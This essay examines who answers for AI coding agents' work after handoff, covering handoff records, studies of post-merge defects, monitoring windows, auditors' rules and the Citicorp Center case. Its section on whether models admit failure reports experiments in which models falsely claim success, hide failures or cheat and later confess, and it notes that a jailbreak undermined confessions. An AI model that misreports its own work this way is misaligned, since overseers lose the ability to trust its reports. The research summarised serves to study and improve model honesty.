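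The project does this so that clients can rely on a finished task and its results staying as they were. That helps in a dispute, because a deployer can't quietly reopen the rounding task and replace what it delivered. Later repairs are still possible if somebody asks for them. MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting business systems, says its own product makes every turn in a conversation a new task and supplies it with the conversation from earlier tasks, as long as the system can reliably identify the user.

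The Agentic AI Foundation explains that A2A treats the agent at the other end as opaque, so the client gets a task's status and results but not the agent's memory, model or plan. The billing company's assistant could learn that the rounding task was complete and collect the new code, but it could not look inside the coding agent to find out which invoices that agent had tested.

The Model Context Protocol standardises how agents use tools and other resources. When it introduced tasks in November 2025, it gave them an expiry time, after which the system holding a task may delete it along with its results. This works for a program that needs its answer within minutes. But if the billing company's only record of the tests expires an hour after the merge, it may be gone by the time the invoices go out three weeks later.

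None of these endings is a sign-off. In A2A, the agent that did the work reports the task as completed, and it can do so before anybody at the billing company has looked at the code. An expiry time only sets how long a record is kept. A deployer that cited either one as proof that it owed nothing more would be mistaking the state of its software for a decision by its customer.

### Whether the approver can own the outcome

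Microsoft's training material for GitHub states that an agent does not assume ownership of outcomes, and the practitioners mentioned earlier, including Osmani, hold much the same view. This view has a lot in its favor, since a closed session cannot answer a customer's complaint or pay for a credit. If a company treated the agent, rather than a person or team, as the owner of the billing code, it would have nobody to call when the month-end run went wrong.

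The main objection is that the approver may not know what the agent knew. An engineer can hardly be responsible for the risk in a set of tests if nobody told them how narrow the tests were. The engineer could have asked, but people rarely ask about a gap they have no reason to suspect, and the agent could have mentioned it in one sentence.

In fairness to the training material, the engineer may know things the agent doesn't, too. The engineer may know that most customers have dozens of charges, or that the company's contracts specify when to round, and the agent may have had no way to find out. Moving ownership to the agent would not combine what the two of them know. A better answer is to leave ownership with the billing company, but let the deployer's claims on the company depend on what the agent disclosed. Whatever the agent left out, the company would still have to put things right with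 its customers, but the deployer could hardly say the company had accepted the risk of that omission.

### What a handoff record needs

A handoff record is what the agent leaves for whoever looks after the work next. It should allow somebody who never saw the original session to watch for faults, report them and undo the change. For the rounding code, the record could be short.

| What to record | In the billing case | What it allows a later holder to do |
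|---|---|---|
| The change in behaviour | The old code added the charges and then rounded; the new code rounds each charge and then adds | Recognise the cause when totals are a few cents out |
| What the tests covered | Every test invoice had a single charge | See which kinds of invoice nobody has tested |
| Assumptions | The two methods give the same total; nobody confirmed which one the customer contracts require | Ask somebody who knows the contracts |
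| What to check, and when | After the month-end run, recalculate some invoices with many charges using the old method | Monitor without having to work out what to look for |
| How to reverse it | The last version before the merge, and a way to list every invoice produced since | Restore the old code and find the customers who need credits |
| Contacts and logs | The team that may change the code, a contact at the deployer, and where the session log is and when it expires | Report to somebody who can act, and look up anything the record leaves out |

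The agent can't pass on authority that it no longer has, so it uses the row on contacts to identify the people who do.

An agent that has made a mistake may not realise it. If the agent had recognised that the two rounding methods could give different totals, it might have fixed the code instead of writing the difference down. The most dependable parts of the record are therefore the ones that don't rely on the agent's judgement. A simple program can save the code from before and after the change, count the charges on each test invoice, and report that none has more than one. An agent's own summary, such as a statement that the tests cover typical invoices, is less reliable, and a wrong summary can leave the engineer worse off than no summary.

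The billing company could test the record before it signs off. It could give the record to a fresh session, or to an engineer who had no part in the job, and ask them to check an invoice with six charges of $1.006 and then restore the old code on a test system. If they needed the original session's help with either task, the record would be missing something, and the agent that could most easily supply it would still be available. The company should also keep the record and the session log at least until the first month-end run is over, because that is when somebody is most likely to need them.

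## Defects found after acceptance and how long to monitor for them

The billing company knows when to check for defects because its invoices go out at the end of the month. Most principals have no such date, so how long to monitor accepted work depends on how often defects appear in that kind of work and how soon. Researchers have started to measure both for agent-written code after it is merged.

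### How merged agent code has fared

The most direct count of defects found after acceptance comes from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, who followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests from five products in popular open-source repositories. For each one, they searched for a later pull request that was labeled a fix, merged into the same repository within 30 days, and changed at least one of the same files. They ignored files that nearly every change touches, such as changelogs. A later fix to the same file may have nothing to do with the agent's change, so these matches were only candidates. Two of the researchers judged 50 matches by hand, and a language model judged the rest. They counted a fix as verified only if it repaired the specific change the agent had made.

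Of the 4,505 merges with a full 30 days of data, 22.9% had a candidate fix and 4.5% had a verified one. One of the researchers re-checked a sample of the model's positive verdicts and found that 90% were right, which would lower the verified share to about 4.1%. But the method misses fixes that took longer than 30 days, changed only other files, or were part of a larger change, so the true share could well be higher.

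During the period with data on both agent and human merges, a verified fix followed 3.68% of agent merges and 2.34% of human ones. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Because fixes are rare, this means a fix was roughly 1.6 times as likely after an agent merge. The interval is wide because the comparison rests on 74 fixed agent merges and 95 fixed human ones.

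The agent product that wrote the faulty change also opened 69.6% of the verified fixes, while people opened 27.4% and other agents opened the rest. These figures don't show whether the same session wrote both the change and the fix, or who noticed the fault. A person may have found it and told the agent to fix it.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, instead measured how often merged changes were reverted, meaning undone by a later commit, within 90 days of the merge.

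| Who wrote the change | Reverted within 90 days | Odds compared with human changes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | 0.50 (0.44–0.57) |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 0.90 (0.60–1.36) |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 1.00 (0.79–1.25) |
| People | 11.5% | – |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 1.10 (0.93–1.31) |
| Devin | 14.5% | 1.31 (1.11–1.54) |

These rates are probably too high. Kraishan searched the later history of the file each pull request changed most, and flagged any commit whose message looked like a revert. Some of those commits may have undone somebody else's change to the same file. The human changes also come from a smaller set of repositories than the agents' changes, so differences between projects may explain part of the gap between Codex and people.

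The products' ranking also depends on the measure. Codex has the lowest revert rate, but Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found verified fixes after 5.5% of its merges, the highest share of the five products. Devin has the highest revert rate, but only 3.7% of its merges had a verified fix. Both studies drew on the same collection of pull requests, AIDev. Maintainers may patch Codex's mistakes and revert Devin's, or the two products may be used in different kinds of projects. Either way, a company could not use these figures to choose the product that needs the least monitoring.

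Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked individual lines of code merged into 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026 and recorded when a later commit changed or deleted each one. Their main measure is the hazard ratio, which here compares the rates at which agent and human lines change. A ratio above 1 means that agent lines change sooner. For all changes combined, the ratio was 1.11, which is not significantly different from 1. It was 1.49 for corrective changes and 1.51 for bug fixes alone. The absolute gap is small, though. By 180 days after the merge, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human ones.

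All of that code is open source, but *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on the private records of a software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to double their output with AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly over the same period. In the one or two weeks after an AI-authored change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

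This is reassuring about the quality of each change but less so about the total work. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 while all pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8. The share of changes reverted therefore fell, but whoever deals with the bad changes still has 40% more of them. The study had no data on incidents or on defects that nobody reverted.

### Why the studies disagree

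Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested how far results like these depend on method. They took 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull requests had added to 215 repositories, and varied nine choices that every such study has to make: how to follow a line when the code around it moves; whether to include copied and machine-generated files; whether to count lines, blocks or whole pull requests; what counts as a modification; how to judge a modification's purpose; whether to compare code across projects or only within them; how to calculate the uncertainty; how long to follow the code; and how to identify who changed it.

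Eighty-eight analyses compared how long agent code and human code lasted before somebody modified it. Half covered Devin, to which developers tend to hand whole tasks, and half covered four products that people supervise more closely (Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code). For the more closely supervised products, agent code lasted longer than human code in 24 of the 44 analyses, there was no difference in 19, and agent code changed sooner in one. For Devin, there was no difference in 40 analyses, its code changed sooner in three, and it lasted longer in one.

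The results for Devin depended most on how the researchers calculated uncertainty. Lines in one project often change together, for instance when somebody rewrites a file, so a thousand lines from one project carry much less information than a thousand lines from separate projects. When the researchers ignored this, 15 of the 22 analyses comparing Devin with people across projects showed that Devin's code changed sooner, but only three did once they allowed for it, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random. Devin and people shared so few projects, though, that this is weak evidence of no difference. Comparisons within projects could only have detected a gap of about threefold or more.

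How soon code changes is also a poor measure of whether it was faulty, since teams often change good code to add features. Xia and Miller's finding that agent code gets more corrective changes is more relevant, but it depends on how researchers decide which changes are corrective. Rahman and colleagues applied the same design to their own data. The hazard ratio for corrective changes was 0.68 when keyword rules were applied first to classify each commit's purpose and 1.37 when language models classified the commits, and neither was significant. The keyword rules matched human judgement poorly. They counted a commit as a repair if its message began with "fix:", even when the commit only restyled code to satisfy a formatting check.

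This does not refute Xia and Miller's result. Their classifier combined rules with a language model and matched one person's labels almost perfectly on a sample of 100 commits. The better of the two re-runs also found a difference in the same direction, as did Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, who reported an odds ratio of 1.62. It seems more likely than not that agent code in these projects needed somewhat more repair than human code, but a deployer or principal should not plan around any exact ratio.

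The studies also seem to disagree about who maintains agent code. Rahman and colleagues found that people made 87.7% of the commits that modified it, while Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents made 69.6% of the fixes. Much of this gap probably comes from what each team counted. Rahman's team counted every later change for at least five months, including new features, while Takerngsaksiri's team counted only verified fixes within 30 days. An agent could fix its own early mistakes while people make nearly all the other changes. It is still unclear who makes most of the repairs, however, because Xia and Miller found that people made more than half of the bug fixes to agent lines.

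The timing of follow-up changes also varies a lot between products. The median delay before Devin modified its own code was 2.8 days, compared with 42 days for Copilot. Rahman and colleagues read 20 of Devin's changes to its own code and judged that 14 continued the original work, either on the same feature or fix or on the next item in a series. An early follow-up to a merge is therefore often a continuation of the work, and a study that counted every follow-up as a repair would make agents look much worse than they are.

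### Defects that nobody has found

A more basic limit of all these studies is that they count a defect only if somebody finds it and acts on it. Code with no recorded fix counts as good, even if nobody has yet run the part that fails. For its first three weeks, the code with the rounding error would count as a success in any of these studies. The 30-day count would include the error only if the company merged a fix within nine days of the month-end run. If no customer complained about the two cents, the error might never appear in the data.

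*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that merged changes can still have undetected problems. The researchers re-ran 30 merged changes that agents claimed would make software faster. Eighteen met the researchers' standard for delivering the claimed speed-up, three gave a smaller improvement than claimed, and nine gave no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs that the tests did not cover. These numbers are not a defect rate for agent code in general, because not every change in behaviour is a fault and the team chose only changes that came with a test. But the researchers actively looked for problems, and their numbers are far higher than any rate based on waiting for a fix.

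Unfound defects can also distort comparisons between agent and human code. Maintainers who distrust agent code and check it harder will find a larger share of its faults than of their own, while those who barely look at it will find a smaller share. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68% while revert rates stayed flat. Quality may have held up, or the flat rate may partly reflect that fewer people were in a position to notice problems.

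Some of the data are also dated. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, Kraishan, and Rahman and colleagues all used AIDev pull requests that mostly date from the first seven months of 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. Xia and Miller's data run to May 2026, and He and colleagues' data run to April 2026. Most of the evidence also comes from public repositories, where anyone can read the code and report bugs. Fewer people can inspect a private billing service, though its customers have more reason to complain.

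### How a watch works

A principal that wants to find faults before its customers do can set up a watch in five steps.

1. The company releases the change to a small share of its traffic, perhaps 1%, and keeps everybody else on the old version. Engineers call this a staged release or a canary release. If nothing goes wrong, the share rises in steps until it reaches 100%.
2. A monitor compares the new version with a baseline, ideally the old version during the same hours, because a busy Monday differs from a quiet Sunday whatever the code does. The comparison has to use a measure that the fault would affect. The new rounding code never crashes, so a count of server errors would stay flat. The monitor needs to recalculate each invoice with the old code and compare the totals.
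3. The company sets the alert threshold before the release, so that nobody can explain away a bad result afterwards. For rounding, the threshold can be a single cent. Noisier measures need more slack. A monitor that tests 20 measures every hour, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, will raise one false alarm an hour on average, and people will soon stop reading them.
4. Alerts go to a named person who can stop the release, with a deputy for holidays.
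5. The watch has an end date, along with a minimum number of relevant cases. The company might end it two days after the month-end run, provided that the monitor has checked at least 100 invoices with several charges. At that point the company retires the old version and cancels the monitor's access.

An agent that changes records can follow the same steps by starting with 100 customers instead of all 50,000. Some work can't be done in stages. If an agent sends one contract to one client, monitoring can only detect the consequences, and a check before sending would help far more.

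### How much traffic it takes to see a fault

Suppose a fault affects a share q of requests. Each request has a chance of 1 − q of avoiding it. If requests are independent, the chance that n of them all avoid it is (1 − q)^n, so the chance of seeing the fault at least once is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

If a fault affects a fraction q of requests, it takes about 3/q requests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A fault that affects one request in a thousand (q = 0.001) therefore takes about 3,000 requests, and a fault ten times rarer takes about 30,000.

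A service with 300,000 requests a day would collect 3,000 requests in a day from a 1% release, or in less than two and a half hours from a 10% release. Either way, those 3,000 requests contain three faulty ones on average. A smaller release therefore takes just as many faults to reveal the problem, but the fault reaches fewer additional people while somebody reads the alert and decides what to do.

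The formula makes two assumptions that often fail. The first is that the monitor can identify each faulty request. A monitor that recalculates invoices can do this, but many monitors only track an overall error rate. If 0.5% of requests fail anyway and the fault raises this to 0.6%, no single failure reveals the fault. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the monitor would need about 86,000 requests on each version, far more than the formula gives for an equally common fault.

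The other assumption is that the requests during the watch resemble the ones that matter. The billing fault violates this assumption if invoices with several charges appear only in the month-end run, three weeks after the merge, and every earlier invoice has a single charge. During a one-week watch, q is then zero, and the formula gives a zero chance of detection whether the monitor checks 3,000 invoices or 3 million. The company would end the watch with a clean result two weeks before the fault appeared.

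The same fault is easy to find in the month-end invoices. If three in ten are wrong, recalculating nine at random gives a 96% chance of catching at least one error. The company could do this before sending the invoices and avoid the credits and apologies.

The agent may not even need to wait. The company probably still has last month's charges, so the agent could run them through the old and new code on the day of the merge and compare the results. This would expose the rounding error within minutes, but it works only for situations that the old data contain. If the company plans to introduce prices with fractions of a cent next month, last month's invoices would all match even if the new code rounds those prices incorrectly.

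### Choosing the watch period

For faults with no known date, past fixes give a starting point for deciding how long to monitor. At the 4.5% rate, about 45 of every 1,000 merges get a fix within 30 days. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that half of the fixes within that window arrive in the first week. That is roughly 3.2 fixes a day in the first week and one a day over the remaining 23 days, so an agent monitoring after the first week would find about a third as much per day as during it.

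Whether to keep monitoring a merge after the first week depends on what each day of monitoring costs and how much finding a fault early saves. The daily chance that a single merge needs a fix is about 0.32% in the first week and 0.1% afterwards. If monitoring costs $1 a day, it is worthwhile in the first week when finding a fault early saves more than about $310, and after that only when it saves more than about $1,020. A fault in billing or medical software could justify months of monitoring, while a cosmetic fault on an internal page might not justify even the first week.

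A longer monitoring period also means more changes to monitor at once. A company that merges 1,000 agent changes a month has about 1,000 to monitor at any time if it follows each for 30 days, but only about 230 if it follows each for a week. The shorter period cuts the load by more than three quarters and still covers the time in which half of the fixes arrive. This is a strong argument for a short period if people do the monitoring, but the argument mostly disappears if a program does it at almost no cost.

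These numbers are rough, partly because they record when each fault was fixed rather than when it was found, which must have been earlier. The first week may also look bad partly because people are paying attention then. A 30-day study cannot measure how many faults surface after day 30. Xia and Miller's longer data support monitoring most closely in the first few weeks, when fixes to both agent-written and human-written lines accumulated fastest, but fixes kept arriving over the 180 days they plotted.

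Half of the fixes made to human changes within 30 days of merging also came in the first week. A company that already has a sensible schedule for monitoring its engineers' changes therefore has no obvious reason to use a different one for agents. The reason to take extra care with agent changes is that they seem to need fixes somewhat more often.

Some merges should be monitored for longer than others, but it is hard to tell which ones. Review time and the number of review comments barely differed between the agent changes that later needed a fix and those that did not. The best sign that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found was the number of commits. Comparing changes in the same repository, and allowing for the number of files, they found that a change with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a verified fix. It is therefore reasonable to monitor a change with many commits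 for a second week. Xia and Miller report that projects that merge more code without review also seem to need more maintenance on agent code relative to human code, so a company that skips review has more reason to monitor changes after the merge.

The best plan for most work is probably a short, close watch, followed by single checks on the dates when something new will happen. For the billing service, the company could compare totals daily for a week, stop, and check again at the first month-end. If the same code also produces annual statements, the company should check the first batch, even if that is eleven months away. This takes much less work than watching for eleven months and is more likely to find the fault, because the checks happen when a fault could show up.

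### Who should watch

A fresh session of the coding agent has advantages for monitoring because it can read the change and the handoff record in minutes and repeat the invoice checks every night. The high share of fixes that come from the same product suggests that agents can often repair such faults once somebody has pointed them out, but it is much weaker evidence that they would notice the faults unprompted.

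The main risk is that the agent repeats its original mistake. If it believed the two rounding methods always gave the same total, it might write a monitor that checks single-charge invoices, or one that recalculates totals with the new method and finds no mismatch. A new session does not solve this, because the same model is likely to make the same assumption.

A separate monitor avoids the problem if somebody else decides what it checks. It can be very simple. A one-page program that adds up the charges, rounds once and compares the result with the invoice would have caught the billing fault on the first bad invoice. But such a monitor finds only the kind of fault its designer thought of. This one would not detect that the new code also dropped the customer's tax number.

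The principal's own staff can notice problems that nobody thought to specify, because they know the contracts and hear the complaints. But agents are leaving them less time to do this. At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The median reviewer still commented on only about three a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. If the same people were asked to watch every merge for a month, they would probably give it similarly limited attention. Xia and Miller found that when agents had written a larger share of a project's code, a larger share of people's commits in the following month were corrections. The increase was modest, at about 8.6% higher odds for every ten percentage points of agent code.

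For most companies, it makes sense to have a separate program do the routine checking, on terms a staff member has approved, and send alerts to a named person, who can then start an agent session to investigate. Only about one merge in 20 gets a fix within a month, so having people inspect every merge would be wasteful, but checking is still worthwhile because a page of code can do it. The duty to monitor after sign-off is therefore small, and it falls mainly on the principal, who has the data. A deployer would take on this duty only if it promised to and the principal gave it access to the data.

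By contrast, software companies have a well-known rule, "you build it, you run it", under which the team that writes a service also keeps it working and gets called when it fails at night. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, made the phrase famous in a 2006 interview. The rule replaced an arrangement in which developers handed finished software to a separate operations team and moved on, much as an agent does once its work is merged.

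The rule has two main justifications, and they apply to agents to different degrees. The first is that the people who wrote the code know it best, so they can find faults faster. A later agent session with a good handoff record has much of that advantage. The second is that people take more care if they expect to be called when something breaks. A session that ends at the merge never gets called, and a night call is no hardship for a new session. For the rule to make anybody more careful, "you" has to mean an organisation or a person, such as the deployer that sells the agent or the engineer who chose to use it.

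Inside one company, the team that accepts code can easily stay responsible for it. If a billing team requests and merges new rounding code, for example, it stays on call for that code whether a person or an agent wrote it. That gives the engineer a reason to ask about the tests before merging, and it keeps somebody familiar with the code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues point out that experienced coworkers usually take over code that developers abandon, but that an agent that writes a change and then makes its own fixes leaves no such coworker. A team that reads each alert and repair will learn how its billing code works even if an agent writes most of it.

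Monitoring is harder when an outside deployer built the code but cannot see it run. The company could give the deployer access to live invoices, but many companies would refuse for good reasons. It could instead send a list of the totals that failed the check and the charges behind each one, with customers' names removed. The deployer could then find the rounding error from the six charges of $1.006, without logging in to the billing service.

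## Reporting errors discovered after handoff

A deployer that never agreed to monitor the billing service may still learn that the rounding code is wrong, for example when its agent reopens the file for another job or when another customer complains that the agent made the same mistake. Auditors do not have to look for errors after signing a report, but they have detailed rules on what to do about any they learn of.

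### The auditor's rule

The PCAOB's AS 2905 covers new information only if it concerns facts that existed on the date of the auditor's report. The rounding error would qualify, but a fault caused by the company's later price changes probably would not.

Once the auditor has established that the information is reliable, they must act if it would have affected the report and people who would care about it are still relying on the accounts. The auditor first advises the client to tell those people. If working out the correct figures would take a long investigation, the client should warn them straight away not to rely on the old ones. The auditor must also make sure the client has done this. If the client refuses, the auditor tells every member of the client's board and then, in most cases, the regulators and anybody known to be relying on the report.

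PCAOB's *AI 22*, an official interpretation of the rule, applies the duty to investigate even to auditors who have resigned or been dismissed. A similar rule would work for a deployer whose contract has ended, because the deployer can send a warning without access to the former customer's systems.

PCAOB's *AS 2901*, a new standard due to take effect on 15 December 2026, applies when an auditor discovers that the audit was inadequate, whether or not the accounts are wrong. An auditor who did not have enough evidence for their opinion must get it or act to stop people relying on the report. By analogy, if the deployer realised that its agent had tested only single-charge invoices, it should run the missing test or tell the company not to rely on the old results, even if nobody had yet seen a wrong total.

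### Citicorp Center

The best-known case of a professional reporting their own error after handoff comes from structural engineering. *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995) describes how William LeMessurier found a flaw in Citicorp Center, a Manhattan tower that stands on columns at the middle of its sides instead of its corners. In May 1978, the year after the tower was completed, he learned that the builders had bolted joints in its wind braces that he had designed as welds. This did not worry him, since bolts are normally safe. In June, a student's question prompted him to prepare a class on the tower, and he calculated the effect of diagonal winds on the braces. These winds increased the strain on some braces by 40%, which increased the load on their bolts by 160%.

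On 24 July, he confirmed that his New York office had designed the bolts for head-on winds only. He consulted the specialists who had tested a model of the tower in a wind tunnel. From their data, he estimated that a storm strong enough to bring it down would come about once every 16 years if the machine that damped its swaying lost power. He considered staying silent. On 31 July, he called the architect's lawyer and his own insurers, who warned him not to discuss the matter with anyone else. On 2 August, he and the architect told a senior executive at Citicorp, and welders later reinforced the joints.

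Some of this story is disputed. Kremer's *(Re)Examining the Citicorp Case* quotes Robert McNamara, who managed the project in LeMessurier's main office. McNamara says that he discussed the change to bolts with LeMessurier when the builders proposed it, and that LeMessurier had studied diagonal winds early on and decided they did not govern the design. If McNamara is right, LeMessurier had known about both the bolts and the diagonal winds for years but had failed to connect them.

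Kremer also criticises what happened after LeMessurier told the bank. Citicorp assured the press that the building was in no danger, which LeMessurier knew was false. City officials and others planned an evacuation of 156 blocks but kept the plan secret from the people who lived and worked there. LeMessurier later defended the "white lies" as a way to avoid spreading terror. The ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers considered a very similar scenario. It accepted that avoiding panic was a legitimate aim, but did not accept that this justified withholding critical information from thousands of people in danger. The auditor's rule also requires more than LeMessurier did, because the auditor must make sure that the client's disclosure reaches those who rely on the work.

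The tower may never have been in danger. Park, Duthinh and colleagues (2019), in *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section*, modelled a similar tower at NIST, the US standards institute. They found that diagonal winds put 20% to 30% less stress on the braces than head-on winds. In NIST's *Blown Away*, Duthinh concludes that if the tower was safe in head-on winds, the repairs were unnecessary, whether the joints were bolted or welded. That condition matters because Morgenstern reports that LeMessurier's team had also left out a standard safety margin when it designed the bolts. The NIST engineers also lacked the original wind-tunnel data, so they used tests of an isolated building in open terrain, whereas Citicorp Center is surrounded by skyscrapers.

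Even if the NIST engineers are right, LeMessurier was right to report the flaw. He had checked his figures with the people who knew most about the tower, and he expected the repairs to cost about $1 million, a small sum compared with the lives at risk. Whether somebody should report a fault depends on the evidence they have at the time and on the harm that could result from staying silent if that evidence is right.

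### Should an agent have to look?

One good reason to spare auditors from continued checking is that repeating an audit takes nearly as much work as doing it the first time. This reason is much weaker for an agent that can run an old invoice through the code in seconds. But checking is only that quick for someone who still has access to the data, and an outside deployer usually does not. Rechecking can also become expensive. A deployer whose agents finish 10,000 jobs a month would have 120,000 to recheck after a year. Checking them all daily at one cent each would cost $1,200 a day, mostly spent on work with nothing wrong.

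The auditor's rule can reward ignorance, though. A deployer that must report any errors it finds, but need not look for them, may prefer not to find any, especially if it pays a penalty for each one it reports.

A reasonable compromise is to require the deployer to look for errors when it has a specific reason to, but not to recheck every job it has finished. If the deployer learns that its agent confused the two rounding methods for one customer, it should search its records for other jobs that changed rounding code and warn those customers. An agent could do most of that search with little human effort, which is a good reason to make it wide.

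### From evidence to a report

To report an error after handoff, an agent must receive evidence of the fault in a session, connect it with the earlier work, recognise the error, and tell somebody who can act. Each of these steps can fail in the billing case.

An agent may never see evidence of an error in its delivered work. An overcharged customer writes to the support desk, which issues a credit and closes the complaint without involving the agent. Or the agent returns to the billing service to add a new currency and never opens the rounding code.

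Even if a session sees the wrong invoice, it may not connect the error with the merge. It might attribute the error to the customer's data and correct that one total by hand. LeMessurier similarly knew about the bolts for weeks before he saw why they mattered.

An agent can recognise the error only if it knows what the code is supposed to do. If it reads only the new code and sees that each charge is rounded, it might assume that the company wanted this, as some contracts require it. Without the old code or the contract terms, the agent cannot tell whether the rounding is intentional.

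Finally, the agent may recognise the error but fail to tell anyone who can act on it. It may mention the error in the last line of a long summary about currencies that nobody reads, or write to an engineer who has left the company.

The chance of a useful report is the product of the chances at each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose evidence reaches a session one time in ten and each later step works nine times in ten:

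0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.07

In an invented example, an agent that always reported the errors it recognised would raise the share of errors reported only from 7% to 8%. Sending every billing complaint to an agent session, along with the handoff record, would raise it to 73%. The example shows why a company should find the weakest step in its reporting process before it pays for a more candid agent.

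### Whether models admit failure

Most of the relevant research concerns the narrower question of whether a model admits that it has just failed. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) studied this mainly with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. The model had to combine four numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. A program can check every answer, so it is clear which attempts failed.

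The researchers started with a version of the model that had learned from examples to report its failures. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. They rewarded the model for solving the problem but not for admitting a failure. They ran this stage 20 times, changing only the random seed, which affects the order of the problems and the answers the model tries.

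The 20 resulting models had similar success rates at the task, between 0.340 and 0.490, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 0.257 to 0.903. That share averaged 0.628, compared with 0.677 before this training, and half of the runs ended above the starting level. How often a model admitted failures after training therefore depended largely on chance, and training did not consistently teach the models to hide them.

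Models that did not admit a failure either stopped without comment or presented the wrong answer as correct. These false claims of success made up 9% to 28% of failures in the small model's runs and 2% to 59% in 19 runs of a larger model with about 7 billion parameters. A false claim is worse than silence for an engineer deciding whether to merge, because it gives them a reason not to check.

When Feng and colleagues changed only how the computer divided up its calculations, which alters tiny rounding errors, admission rates ranged from 0.186 to 0.848. A deployer therefore should not assume that a retrained model will report failures as often as the last version did, even if it scores the same on the task. However, smaller experiments with two other model families, Gemma and Phi, did not show such a large spread, and results from number puzzles don't measure how common the problem is in real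 use.

The researchers also found that the small models nearly always reached a point where a report could begin, but differed in whether they then admitted the failure. Inserting the paragraph break that usually came before a report made admissions more frequent and more consistent. Adding a message that a checker had found the answer wrong did not make admissions more consistent. A model with this kind of training might therefore not report the rounding error even when shown proof of it.

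To find out whether the problem was specific to failure, the researchers taught the model a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question." When nothing in the prompt determined whether to use it, its frequency after training ranged from 0 to 0.90. They then ended each prompt with either "Marker: A" or "Marker: B" and trained the model to use the phrase only after A. The model followed this rule perfectly in all 20 runs halfway through training, and still did in 19 at the end.

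An explicit rule can thus keep a behaviour stable, but the model in the experiment could read the marker, whereas a model usually has to work out for itself that it has made a mistake. A deployer could provide a similar marker by having a separate invoice monitor print a fixed warning for each mismatch, and could require the agent to report every one. But the model in the experiment learned its rule in training, so a written instruction might be less reliable.

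As a remedy, Feng and colleagues penalised the model during reinforcement learning for drifting from its starting behaviour on answers that were wrong but in the right format. For the small model, the standard deviation of the admission rate across runs fell from 0.189 to 0.089, while the average barely changed and the model solved somewhat fewer problems. In 19 pairs of runs with the larger model, false claims of success fell from 27% to 14% of failures, silent failures fell from 21% to 2%, and the success rate rose slightly. The penalty preserves a habit the model already has, so it would do little for a model that never reported late discoveries.

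OpenAI researchers Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried rewarding admissions directly. They trained GPT-5-Thinking to produce a confession, a separate report on whether its main answer had broken any rules. Members of the team, quoted by Willison (2026), explain that they reward a confession only for its honesty. A model that cheated on the task keeps its reward for the task and can earn another by admitting this, so it has no reason to hide the cheating. When the model lied or left out shortcomings in its main answer, it often confessed honestly, and training modestly improved the honesty of its confessions.

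The blogger abhishuoza later reproduced the main results informally with a model of about 8 billion parameters. The model's confessions stayed honest under instructions that encouraged dishonesty, except when it was given an explicit jailbreak, a prompt designed to override its training. But their honesty depended heavily on whether the model could check its own work. Even an honest agent would not report an error if it believed the two rounding methods always gave the same total.

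All of these experiments test whether a model admits a failure when it happens. None gives a model new evidence, weeks later, about work that somebody has already accepted, and there seem to be no published tests of that situation. The results may not carry over to it. A new session has no answer of its own to defend, which might make it more candid, but it is also busy with another job and nobody has asked it to judge old work.

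A direct test would not be hard to build. Researchers could plant a known error in code that an earlier session had delivered, give a new session an unrelated job in nearby code, and record whether it opened the faulty file, recognised the error, traced it to the earlier change and told the right person. They would also need to run the same jobs with correct code to count false alarms.

### What to report, and to whom

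Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* says that a user who asks for one bug fix probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should "point out (but not necessarily fix)" other bugs it notices. This advice suits most errors discovered after handoff. A session working on the currency job could report such an error within its permissions, and the company would decide whether a fix was worth the risk.

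However, reporting every suspicion would be a mistake. Suppose an agent comes across 1,000 merged changes, 45 of them faulty, in line with the share that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found needed a fix within a month. If it spots 80% of the faulty changes and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, it will send 36 correct reports and about 48 false ones. With more than half of the reports wrong, people would soon ignore them, or might undo correct work.

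The agent should therefore try to reproduce a fault before reporting it. If this meant the agent wrongly flagged only 1% of sound changes, without losing any correct reports, only about 10 of the 46 reports would be false. For the rounding error, the agent only needs to run a six-charge invoice through the old and new code. If confirming a fault would take days and the next invoices go out tomorrow, the agent should follow the auditors' practice and send a warning first, clearly marked as unconfirmed.

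AS 2905 also advises auditors who have to warn outsiders themselves to be precise and factual, disclose no more than necessary, and avoid commenting on anybody's conduct or motives. A report on the rounding error could follow this advice in a few sentences: "The rounding change merged three weeks ago bills six charges of $1.006 as $6.06. The old code gives $6.04. Other invoices with several charges may also be wrong. I have not checked the contracts or changed any code."

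The agent should send the report in its own message to the team that can change the billing code, and ask the team to confirm receipt. If nobody replies, the agent should try the next contact in the handoff record. It should also send a copy to any outside deployer, because the same fault may affect the deployer's other customers.

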